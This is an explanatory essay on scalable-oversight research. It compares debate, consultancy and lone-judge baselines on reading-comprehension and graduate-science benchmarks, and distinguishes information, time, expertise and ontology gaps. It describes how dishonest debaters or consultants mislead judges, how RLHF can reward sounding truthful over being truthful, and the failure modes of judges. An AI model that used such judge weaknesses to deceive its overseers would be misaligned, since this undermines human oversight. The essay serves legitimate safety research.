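# Expertise and ontology gaps that reading-comprehension oversight tasks do not capture

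## How is oversight tested before there are superhuman systems to oversee?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to help people accurately supervise AI systems on work they could not judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei and colleagues used the phrase in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human time for oversight in training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on limited human ability, and asks how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

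Oversight needs testing because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. This process rewards truth only as far as the people scoring can recognize it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if those people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

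Some tasks avoid this difficulty because people don't have to grade the work. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that probably makes moves even top players could not reliably recognise as good. It can be trained anyway, because the result of the game supplies the training signal. Cotra calls tasks such as health advice "fuzzy" because no simple algorithm can grade the work. People have to grade it instead, and they may know less than the model. The methods meant to help them are still used mostly in experiments, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using such protocols in production.

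### Sandwiching

These methods are hard to test because they are meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, and a test needs known answers. Cotra proposes sandwiching to address this. It uses a model that is more capable than one group of people at some task but less capable than another group. Researchers then try to help the less capable group reach the judgments that the more capable group would have made.

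In one of her examples, expert software engineers train a model to write short functions, using their own demonstrations and feedback. The researchers then look for a process by which people who cannot code could train a model to perform as well as that one. She sketches similar projects for long answers in economics or physics, with supervisors who know very little of the field, and for translation between English and French, with supervisors who are fluent in only one of the two. The researchers could give the weaker supervisors plenty of help, such as using models to explain technical terms or summarise relevant papers, or splitting a problem into pieces small enough for many people to share.

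Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts repeatedly try to get reliable work out of the model until they are convinced that they have succeeded. Experts take part only after that, when they compare the result with what a model does under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and repeat the process. They aim for a method that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, because there will be no outer loop for a system that outperforms every expert.

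For the same reason, the non-experts may not use any help from the experts while they work, including anything the experts have already written. In the medical version, people with no clinical training must get sound advice out of a language model without asking a clinician or consulting a textbook or any other medical literature.

Actual experiments relax the design. Bowman and colleagues let their participants talk to a model but not retrain it, and used multiple-choice questions so that an answer key could replace the experts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, kept the answer key and also replaced the non-expert humans with weaker language models, which are cheaper and faster. In both cases, a human or model judge must decide which answer is right and is scored on how often it does so.

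That score needs more than one comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lay judges working alone get 55 of 100 diagnoses right, the model gets 75, and physicians get 95. Lay judges who reach 70 with the model's help have improved a good deal, but they would have done better by copying the model. At 75 they may simply be copying it. Only a score above 75 clearly shows that human supervision has added something, and the goal is 95. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that an oversight method should beat plain deference to the model it oversees.

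Even a perfect score would show only that a method works on a model whose answers experts can still mark. Applying the result to superhuman systems is an extrapolation, and the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the reasoning behind it. If a method lifts non-experts to expert level, that is evidence that experts using the same method could get reliable work from a system beyond their own level. Cotra states this assumption openly and attaches conditions. The tools must not have had the experts' knowledge built into them, and similar tools must have worked in several domains and for people at several levels of ability. If so, she sees no particular reason for them to stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. Her argument relies heavily on the word "slightly", which treats the difference between the two situations as one of degree.

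### Debate, consultancy and the judge alone

Debate is the method with the most experiments behind it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. In the usual experiment, a question has two candidate answers, and two copies of a model each defend one of them in short statements over several rounds. A judge follows the exchange and then picks an answer. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Debate favours the truth only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

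Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a baseline for debate. A single consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that judges could read as much argument per round as in a debate. The set-up is a deliberate worst case of RLHF, with one well-informed adviser and no opponent to contradict it. A judge who always believes the consultant will score 50 per cent, the same as chance. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

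Open consultancy differs from standard consultancy only in that the advocate argues for the answer it prefers. Deference now does much less harm, since a judge who always agrees with the model will score exactly what the model scores. The remaining danger is that a capable model sincerely holds a wrong answer and argues for it well. Recchia and colleagues explain that the term has two senses. Roger, who introduced it in 2024, meant a consultant also trained on the judge's approval, so that it learns to convince. Kenton and colleagues left out this training, as did Recchia and colleagues, who remark that even this gentler version is hard to beat reliably.

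The simplest baseline is the judge alone, given the question and the answers but no AI help. When a task depends on a text, Kenton and colleagues run this baseline without the text to get a floor for the judge's performance, and with the full text to get a rough ceiling. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ask each judge for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate, and use the responses from before the debate as the floor. Any claim that debate "works" depends on which baseline was used, because debate can beat consultancy comfortably and still leave the judge no better off than with no help.

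### Four ways to handicap a judge

Sandwiching requires a judge who does worse than the experts, but it doesn't specify why the judge does worse. A commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* identified two easy ways to create this gap early on: take people who could do the task, then give them too little time or withhold some relevant facts. Michael and colleagues withheld facts by having judges answer questions about a short story that only the debaters had read. They list this "limited notion of expertise gap" among their study's limitations. Kenton and colleagues make a similar distinction between judges who lack a text and judges who are weaker in skill or reasoning.

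The working categories below combine distinctions like these and add one more. They are not a standard taxonomy. Suppose a model has read a patient's file and named a disease, and a judge must decide whether the diagnosis is right.

A competent physician who has not seen a patient's file has an information gap. She knows what would count for and against a given disease, and lacks only the facts about this patient. If a debater quotes the one blood result that rules the disease out, she will recognise its significance, and that settles the question. Giving her the file closes the gap entirely.

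An overseer who has only 90 seconds with a two-hundred-page file will probably miss the decisive result in it. The obstacle is time, so giving her more time removes it. An assistant who points her to page 140 nearly removes it too, because she can assess the result herself.

If an accountant replaces the physician and has the file for a week, he may well find the abnormal result, since laboratories flag such results. But he cannot judge its significance. He does not know whether a slightly raised value matters in a patient of this age on these drugs, or whether the grey patch on the scan is a tumour. This is an expertise gap, which medical training would close but more documents or time would not. The training takes years, but there are teachers who know what to teach and can tell when he has learned it. Part of what he would learn is tacit skill, meaning ability gained by practice that its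 holder cannot fully put into words.

Finally, suppose the diagnosis rests on a category that no physician has. The model groups patients in a way that cuts across all the named diseases, and its grouping predicts who will recover on which drug. A concept that a system uses and no human yet has is a superhuman abstraction. A judge who faces one has an ontology gap, meaning that she lacks the concepts the system uses to represent the case. Even the best physician alive, with the whole file and a year to study it, could still be unable to say whether this patient belongs to the group. At present nobody can teach her the concept, because someone would first have to extract it from the model and put it into a form that a person could learn.

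The ontology gap also breaks sandwiching, because nobody can mark the judge's answers at the end. For the other judges, someone has the file, the hours or the training to do so. Researchers could instead wait for outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. Cotra considers outcomes as a check on models that surpass every expert, and thinks they could serve in research, though she finds it scary to rely on them entirely for training. Researchers could also simulate the gap by choosing judges who lack a concept that specialists have. That is practicable, but it turns the ontology gap back into an expertise gap, because the specialists could teach the judges the concept.

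Medicine, the standard example of sandwiching, is a slightly favorable test of the method. Another comment under Cotra's post points out that people hardly disagree about the ontology medical advice should use, meaning the things and categories it should refer to. The model, judge and expert can therefore mostly use the same words for the same things.

Real cases mix the four gaps, so the label for a case identifies the gap that hinders the judge most. The accountant would get more done in his week if he could look things up, and each fact he found would fill an information gap that was part of his expertise gap. Time and skill can also substitute for each other. A radiologist may see in seconds what a student needs an hour to find, so a deadline that doesn't affect the radiologist may be far too short for the student. And a model may use an unfamiliar category for one step of a diagnosis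 and ordinary ones for the rest.

Much of the best-known evidence on debate comes from judges who had not read the story being debated, and Bowman and colleagues gave some of their participants a story but only five minutes to use it. Success despite missing text or limited time may predict success despite gaps in expertise and ontology. Michael and colleagues point out that their debaters had to draw on a source far too long to fit into the debate, which is also true of hard scientific questions, and a method that brings out the relevant evidence should help any judge. But they also say it is unclear how the result would carry over to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning skill. Kenton and colleagues expect the eventual gap between people and superhuman systems to have many dimensions, including mathematical reasoning and creativity, and Carro and colleagues hold that every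 existing set-up, including their own, only approximates that gap.

Reading-comprehension tasks may not show how well oversight works when the judge lacks expertise. When a debater shows the judge the right line of a medical file, a physician who lacked only the file, or the time to read it, can settle the question with skills she already had. An accountant shown the same line still has to decide which debater is reading it correctly, because he lacks medical training.

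## What gap do reading-comprehension tasks create?

The story experiments take their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long English texts. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it to test whether language models could take in a whole document instead of a few hundred words. Three quarters of its 6,737 questions are about short fiction, mostly science fiction, and the rest are about magazine articles and other non-fiction. The texts run from about 1,500 to 6,000 words.

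Freelance writers read each text in full and wrote ten questions about it, with four options each. Crowd workers then tried the questions in two ways. In the timed check, five workers read the question and options, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to answer without it. In the untimed check, three or five workers read the text carefully before answering and took as long as they liked. Pang and colleagues label a question "hard" if most of the timed workers got it wrong but the untimed workers agreed on an answer and found the question clear. Half the questions in the collection, 3,360, are labeled hard.

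"Hard" here therefore means hard to answer by skimming. When new readers with no time limit tried a sample of the hard questions, their majority answer was right 89.1 per cent of the time. The timed and untimed checks drew on the same group of 45 crowd workers, who needed no special training. The successful readers had most of an hour with the text. They rated about a quarter of the hard questions as needing at least a third of the text, rather than a single line. But any competent reader of English can meet that demand by reading on, so the gap is one of access to the text and time to read it.

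### Judges who had the text but little time

The first debate experiments on these questions gave judges the full text but limited their reading time. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds with a full story and asked them to choose between two answers. Sometimes the workers had only the story. Sometimes they also had up to three short excerpts supporting each answer, chosen by writers who knew the story, and could click an excerpt to see it in the text. In a third condition, they had the excerpts and a written argument for each answer, including the wrong one.

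The excerpts raised workers' accuracy, which was highest when they saw the excerpts without the arguments. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

One possible reason was that the two arguments never answered each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also replaced the 90-second limit with five minutes per judgment and kept only the better half of a pool of 32 judges. In one question, judges had to identify an alien ship's main concern. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is nearly the same but has bounty hunters in place of the masters. Both writers quote the ship's machine saying that its masters will be displeased if the humans arrive damaged. The dishonest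 writer treats this as a hint of bounty hunters, and the honest one replies that the story never mentions any.

The rebuttals made no statistically significant difference either. Judges with the story and the excerpts were right 74.8 per cent of the time. Those who also read arguments were right 72.8 per cent of the time, and 72.2 per cent after the rebuttals. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate doesn't help with reading comprehension, though they thought it might still help with highly technical tasks.

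Michael and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for these null results. A judge who can skim the story may learn more that way than from the debaters, so she has little reason to pay attention to them. This fits the success of the excerpts, which she reads herself but doesn't have to search for. If that is right, the two experiments are evidence against using debate to save time for people who could do the work themselves, but they don't tell us much about its value for people who couldn't.

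### Judges who never saw the text

Michael and colleagues gave judges no access to the text, so they saw only the parts that the debaters chose to quote. The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. All of them served as both debaters and judges, so as a group the judges had the same skills and training as the debaters and lacked only access to the story.

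The questions came from the hard subset, and the researchers concentrated on those that needed more than a sentence or two of context, because a debater could settle the simplest ones with a single quotation. At the end of each session the judge gave a probability for each answer. Her score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability she gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. Answering "50 per cent" at once scores −1. Ending with 90 per cent on the correct answer scores about −0.15 before the charge for extra rounds, and 90 per cent on the wrong answer scores about −3.3. A judge who wants a high average should therefore report what she really believes. The charge for extra rounds is there because debaters with unlimited time could end up quoting the whole story, which would close the gap without any help from debate.

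Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies, a difference that is just significant (p = 0.04). The study had no separate group of unaided judges, but in 91 per cent of debates the judge's opening estimate lay between 45 and 55 per cent, so judges usually started close to chance. Some official answers looked doubtful to debaters who had read the story, and Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfectly informed judge would have matched the answer key only about 92.5 per cent of the time.

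They also ran sessions in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model in 2023, took the experts' role. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time in debate and 80 per cent in consultancy, with no detectable difference. GPT-4 argued poorly in debate. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35 per cent of what it quoted had already been quoted. It was also bad at deceiving judges, and an opposing debater helps most against a skilled deceiver. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74 per cent when it defended the right one, whereas human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time.

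Judges saw very little of the story. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters per round, so a round could reveal at most 500 characters, or about 1.8 per cent of a story that averaged 27,700. Over an average debate of 2.7 rounds, the limit was 1,350 characters, a little under 5 per cent. Debaters used less than this, quoting about 362 new characters per round, or 3.5 per cent of the story over the whole debate. Consultants revealed more, 5.8 per cent, but their judges did worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate gains credibility when an opponent who has read the whole story fails to refute it, while a lone consultant has to keep producing evidence.

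The honest debater's claim that the story never mentions bounty hunters shows how this could work. No quotation can prove the claim, but if the story did mention them, the other debater would have every reason to quote the line.

Michael and colleagues then went through the human sessions in which the judge chose wrongly, about 25 debates and 25 consultancies, and recorded the causes. A single mistake could have several. The most frequent were these:

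| Cause of the wrong judgment | Debates (%) | Consultancies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | n/a | 52 |
| Honest debater failed to present important evidence | 46 | 20 |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38 | 20 |
| Dishonest debater played on a false intuition of the judge's | 29 | 24 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25 | 8 |
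| Honest debater did not respond to the opponent | 21 | 0 |
| Judge misread the question | 17 | 4 |
| The question or its official answer was faulty | 13 | 4 |

The largest entries in the list concern evidence the judge never saw, or arguments she was shown but didn't notice. No entry describes a judge who studies the decisive quotation but lacks the training to tell what it implies. We would expect the accountant with the medical file to make that mistake, but a judge working from a science fiction story has hardly any chance to make it.

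### What a verified quotation does for the judge

Debaters in this experiment could argue however they liked, but the software highlighted any text quoted word for word from the story. The judge therefore knew which quotes were genuine, and she could understand them without help. For example, anyone can see that a line saying the machine's masters will be displeased by damaged passengers supports "unharmed" but not "bounty hunters".

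Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured how much the quotations contribute. They ran a larger version of the hidden-story experiment with language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. A tool checked each quotation against the text and marked it as verified or not. With a model as judge, they compared debates with arguments alone, quotations alone, and both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, since the dishonest side could lie more easily. It was highest with quotations alone, so the prose around the quotations helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on quotations.

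Khan and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They point out that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is true, and the judge would have no way to find out. They expect debates in other fields to need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics.

Software could confirm that a sentence appears in a tax statute, but a lay judge still wouldn't know whether the sentence applies to a particular taxpayer or whether a later ruling has superseded it.

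Some knowledge may not fit into quotations. Even with stories, Khan and colleagues found that in 26 per cent of the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate by quoting. Michael and colleagues note that their debaters could support an answer with a few short passages, but that this may not be possible for knowledge of very complex patterns or knowledge built up from many examples, such as honed expert intuition and specialised know-how. They add that the people or systems with this knowledge may not know how to justify it briefly. Khan and colleagues also note that a model often can't trace what it learned in training to a source a judge could check.

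Michael and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses besides their limited notion of an expertise gap. Their judges began without strong opinions, so the experiment didn't test debate against a judge's existing bias. The dishonest debaters may also have missed strategies that a more capable system would find, in which case the 84 per cent overstates how well the method works. Obfuscated arguments, which are too tangled for either side to pin down the faulty step, caused no significant trouble with stories, but the researchers want to watch for them on harder questions.

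### Trials without a hidden text

Khan and colleagues reported better results than the earlier work. With GPT-4-Turbo arguing both sides of the debate, human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy and model judges 76 per cent, compared with 60 and 48 per cent without help. With consultancy, human judges reached 78 per cent and model judges only 54. Selecting debaters' statements for persuasiveness made judges more accurate, while selecting consultants' statements the same way made them less accurate. These results were the first strong sign that language models could debate usefully, and for a while people cited them as evidence for debate in general.

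Soon after publication, one reader objected in an online discussion that the abstract claimed too much. He wrote that the set-up effectively treats the judge and the debaters as equally clever and gives the debaters more information. Future systems might differ from their overseers in that way, he said, but this is far from certain. He had also heard of negative results on other tasks, and thought readers should take the paper as evidence of one case where debate works well. He thought a more natural test would use physics questions and a notably weaker judge, and compare debate with letting that judge solve the problem alone.

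An author of the paper largely agreed, and the abstract now specifies the QuALITY task and describes the judges as "otherwise as capable" as the debaters. Khan and colleagues had first tried other tasks, which they report in an appendix. On nine of ten benchmarks, GPT-4 scored lower when judging debates between copies of itself, with no hidden information, than when answering the questions directly. They also tried a setup closer to a gap in ability, in which a weaker model, Claude 2, judged debates between copies of GPT-4 on questions from school and university subjects, but the debates brought no improvement.

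The author who replied thought these failures should not count for very much, since the team had spent only a few weeks on the work and had trained no models for the purpose. The failures have several possible explanations, and only some concern the judge. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 was too weak at weighing arguments to benefit from debate. When the judge and debaters know the same things, the judge can ignore the debate and answer from memory, and a transcript may only add noise. The debaters also often gave up, because training had inclined them towards honesty. A model told to defend a wrong answer in mathematics would sometimes concede or admit the error it had planted.

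That last difficulty is one reason Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY. A long story usually contains quotations that make the best wrong answer look plausible, so both sides have something to argue. This is a sensible reason to choose a test, but it means the positive result comes from a task the team picked partly because debate ran smoothly on it. The author said he would change his mind about debate if a newer generation of debaters failed to help a GPT-4 judge on questions where the newer models were much better. Kenton and colleagues later compared hidden-text tasks with tasks that have no hidden text.

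### The case for testing with stories

QuALITY is still a reasonable instrument, because researchers can get an answer key they trust for questions about a short story by paying several people to read it. Pang and colleagues discarded about 12 per cent of the questions their writers produced because readers reached no clear majority answer or thought the question unclear. The key still has faults, as the 92.5 per cent ceiling shows, but a careful reader can find them in an afternoon.

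Using fiction also keeps judges from relying on prior knowledge. A judge who gets a chemistry question right after a debate may have remembered the answer from school, in which case researchers would wrongly credit the debate. She can't remember what happened on an invented spaceship unless she has read the story. Model judges are a possible exception, since these stories are in the public domain and are probably in their training data. But model judges that saw only the question and the answers did no better than chance, so memory doesn't seem to have helped them. Michael and colleagues also argue that hiding the source from a judge better simulates overseeing a far more knowledgeable system than letting her skim it.

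The strongest argument for these tasks is that overseers make mistakes because they haven't seen the evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, studied this in language models that check other models' output. They ran the same judge on public benchmarks with and without the material that the output had to respect.

In one example, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The answering system had retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge that saw only this reply passed it in three separate runs, because it reads like a careful answer from a system that declines to guess. The same judge flagged the reply when it also had the passages. One of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, so spotting the mistake requires no knowledge of building.

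On a benchmark that tests whether judges can tell if a document supports a claim, three judges without the document had a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. With the document, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but without the document it scored lower than the cheapest did with it. On another benchmark, a judge given only the most relevant 11 per cent of the source kept 98 per cent of its ability to find errors. This resembles the debates in which 3.5 per cent of a story was enough, and it suggests that much of what a good debater contributes is selecting the right passage.

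Missing evidence does further harm when a system acts on the judge's report. In one test, models revised their own answers in response to the judge's criticism. When the judge had seen neither the user's request nor the requirements, the share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84 to 70 per cent. Telling the models to revise without giving them any criticism raised the share to 87 per cent.

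The paper is a preprint by three researchers at a company, Hosho. They committed to detailed predictions in advance and report that most of the quantitative ones failed, so their measurements deserve more trust than their theory. But the measurements show that an information gap can badly impair an otherwise competent judge, and that filling it can bring a large improvement. Even with the whole document available, the best of the three judges had a balanced accuracy of only 0.795, so the remaining errors were not caused by a missing document.

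## What gap do graduate-level science questions create?

A test of expertise needs questions that stay hard even when the judge has plenty of time and can look things up. In 2023 David Rein and seven colleagues published a collection of such questions called GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). Five of the eight also worked on Michael and colleagues' hidden-story debates.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the collection, which it uses for another purpose. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each. Experts who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65 per cent of questions correctly, or 74 per cent after discounting mistakes identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, although they could use the web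 freely and spent over 30 minutes per question on average.

An ordinary reader can answer most questions about a QuALITY story after spending most of an hour with it. Capable people who had half an hour and the whole web to answer a graduate-level science question scored only nine percentage points above chance. They mainly lacked knowledge of the field, rather than documents or time. Weeks of study might have improved their answers, but they would have been learning the field by then.

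GPQA Diamond, the standard subset for testing new models, has 198 questions. It includes a question only if two experts independently answered it correctly and most non-experts got it wrong. QuALITY's "hard" label follows a similar rule, but success on GPQA came from years of training rather than from reading a story.

### What the questions add and what they leave out

Suppose a physicist is asked which compound remains after three chemical reactions in a row. She can look up each reagent in minutes, but her sources will describe several ways the second reagent can react, depending on the molecule and the conditions. She has to decide which one applies to the product of the first reaction. If she picks the wrong one, her third step starts from the wrong molecule. Her lack of background knowledge therefore hampers her searching as well as her reasoning, because she can't tell a relevant source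 from one that merely mentions the same reagent.

In a debate over a graduate-level chemistry question, one debater might claim that the second reagent attacks a certain group of atoms, while the other says the conditions prevent it. Both can quote genuine textbook sentences, and the judge would need to know some chemistry to tell which sentence applies to the molecule, a problem that judges of story debates rarely had.

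GPQA still tests a narrow kind of expertise. Each question has four options, and a specialist decided in advance which one is right. Experts at work mostly produce longer answers, such as a treatment plan or a study design, without a list of candidates to choose from, and these can be good in some respects and bad in others. Someone judging such work may also have to notice that something is missing, whereas multiple-choice options already contain everything the judge has to consider. Short text questions also test little manual or visual skill.

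The questions also use only concepts that textbooks already contain, so GPQA can create an expertise gap but not an ontology gap.

The answer key for graduate-level science questions is harder to check than one for questions about stories. When specialists miss a third of the science questions, some of those misses may be due to flawed questions, and finding out takes another specialist rather than an afternoon reading the story.

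### The same questions with and without a hidden text

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind included GPQA in a comparison of oversight methods. They drew 128 questions from each of nine tasks and gave every question two possible answers. In three of the tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see.

| Task | Subject | Text hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Science fiction stories | The story |
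| BoolQ | Facts from Wikipedia | The article |
| GPQA-extractive | Graduate-level science | An expert's explanation of the correct answer |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | None |
| MMLU | School and college subjects | None |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods | None |
| GSM8KQA | School mathematics, answered with short programs | None |
| PrOntoQA | Logical deductions from made-up premises | None |
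| MMMU | College subjects, with images | None |

Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, debated each question for three rounds, with at most 150 words a turn. The model wrote four versions of each turn and picked the most persuasive. From weakest to strongest, the judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro (roughly equal), and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. On the tasks without a hidden text, a judge's only disadvantage was being a weaker model than the debaters.

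Reducing the options from four to two makes the science questions easier. If people either know an answer or guess blindly, outsiders' scores would rise from 34 per cent to about 56 per cent, and experts' scores from 65 per cent to about 77 per cent. The difference between the two groups would shrink from 31 points to 21.

GPQA and GPQA-extractive draw on the same collection of questions, and only GPQA-extractive has a hidden text, but they are not a clean controlled comparison because that text is very different from a story. It is an expert's explanation of why one of the two answers is right, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it makes GPQA much simpler. In the chemistry example, it might state that the conditions protect the group of atoms from the second reagent. A judge who sees that sentence, marked as a genuine quotation, only has to notice which answer it favours, because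 the expert has already done the reasoning that requires chemistry.

Hiding the text therefore turns an expertise gap into an information gap. The instructions for these tasks also present the debate to the judge as one about a "reading comprehension question based on a short article".

Kenton and colleagues plot accuracy for each task, but they test for differences between methods by type of task. That is reasonable, because 128 questions are too few to reveal a small effect. A judge who gets 60 per cent of them right has a margin of error of roughly eight points in either direction. The pattern for each judge is therefore a pattern across the three tasks with a hidden text and the five text-only tasks without one:

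| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, no text hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Three of the four judges did better with a debate than alone when a text was hidden from them, but only GPT-3.5 did when no text was hidden. Its improvement had a p-value of 0.037, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about four times in a hundred, so one such result among four judges is weak evidence. On the questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate again made no significant difference.

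Debate beat consultancy on these tasks, as it had with stories, though consultancy is a weak baseline. When there was a text, every judge did best by reading it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak model makes better use of information when it gets it directly than when it gets it through an oversight method.

In the story debates, Michael and colleagues' human judges mostly went wrong because they had not seen important evidence or had overlooked an argument. Kenton and colleagues found a different kind of mistake when they read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical error despite having the whole problem in front of it, and often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. The judge was as capable as the debaters, so these debates don't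 test a gap in expertise, but they do show that pointing out an error may not be enough. The TruthfulQA mistakes are weaker evidence about judging because half of them arose from ambiguous questions.

### Debaters who choose their own answer

Assigning a model a wrong answer helps test a judge, but a deployed model would normally give the answer it prefers. Kenton and colleagues therefore selected the sessions in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. That answer was right 88 per cent of the time on tasks with a hidden text, 84 per cent on text-only tasks without one, and 71 per cent on questions with images.

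In these open consultancies, judges were about as easily convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, where another copy of the model argued against the preferred answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices but accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones. On tasks without a hidden text, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with consultancy and debate, and weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

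Debate can help a judge catch more of a model's errors without raising the judge's accuracy. At the 84 per cent rate, the model prefers the right answer on 84 of 100 questions and the wrong one on 16. If debate saves the judge from five of those 16 errors but also leads it to reject five of the 84 right answers, its total score doesn't change. This might still be worthwhile in training, where approving a model's mistakes could reinforce them. Kenton and colleagues regard noticing those mistakes as perhaps the most important thing for a weak judge to do.

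Fabien Roger, who introduced open consultancy, was not surprised that judges did badly when the consultant was mistaken. In a comment on the work of Kenton and colleagues, he described the method as a way of extracting what a model believes. He did not expect it to catch a model's errors.

### Does a more persuasive debater help?

If debate is to remain useful as AI improves, better debaters should make judges more accurate. To test this, Kenton and colleagues used four models as debaters, with Gemini 1.5 Pro taking part both with and without the step that picks the best of four arguments. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge 512 pairings, using opening arguments only, and gave each debater an Elo rating, like those of chess players. The expected chance that debater *i* beats debater *j* was

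1 / (1 + 10^((Eⱼ − Eᵢ)/500))

where Eᵢ and Eⱼ are their ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 61 per cent of the time.

When debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, those with higher ratings led to more accurate judgments. On tasks without a hidden text, their ratings varied less and made less difference to accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on debaters for information they can't get elsewhere. All the debaters found it easier to win with the right answer, but on tasks without a hidden text, this advantage did not clearly grow with skill. Khan and colleagues had found that it did grow with skill when they tested debate on QuALITY, and this was one of their main reasons for optimism.

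### Rival explanations

These results fit the idea that debate helps mainly by passing on hidden information, but the comparison changes both the judge's access to a text and the information available to the debaters. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that GPT-4 answered 39 per cent of GPQA questions correctly when the dataset came out, so even leading models of that period often couldn't identify the right answer. An honest debater can't explain why its answer is correct if it can't work out the reason. In GPQA-extractive, it can read the reason in the expert's explanation. Debate on plain GPQA could therefore fail because the debaters can't produce a good argument, even if the judge would have understood one.

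The two types of task also leave different amounts of room for improvement. A judge that hasn't seen a story starts near chance, and the story contains the answer to nearly every question. On the other tasks, the judge already knows a good deal, and the debaters know only somewhat more. If a judge gets 75 per cent right alone and the debaters' own answers are right 84 per cent of the time, their extra knowledge can raise the judge's accuracy by about nine points at most, and a confusing debate can easily lower it by that much. A fairer comparison would match the tasks on the judge's accuracy alone and the debaters' accuracy.

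Another possibility is that the judges were too weak. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B probably couldn't learn much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had no gap to overcome when it judged copies of itself and no text was hidden. They put most weight on the other two judges, which showed a small benefit or none. Later work partly supports this explanation. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that debate on code and logic, with nothing hidden, helped judges above a certain level of capability. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped humans correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI models, so experiments with model judges may underestimate how much debate can help people.

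Kenton and colleagues also suggest that honesty training may have hampered the dishonest debaters, as it had in Khan and colleagues' trials. This explains the weak results less convincingly, because a dishonest debater that argues poorly should make the judge's task easier. If the training affected the comparison between debate and the judge answering alone, it more likely made debate look better than it would with a skilled dishonest debater.

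The lack of training for debate is harder to dismiss. In theory, debate leads to accurate judgments only after the debaters have been trained to play as well as they can, and these models were only prompted. The judges had a similar disadvantage, because developers usually train and test models on answering questions directly, which made judging a debate less familiar than answering alone. Kenton and colleagues think a limited amount of training in judging debates might be enough to help.

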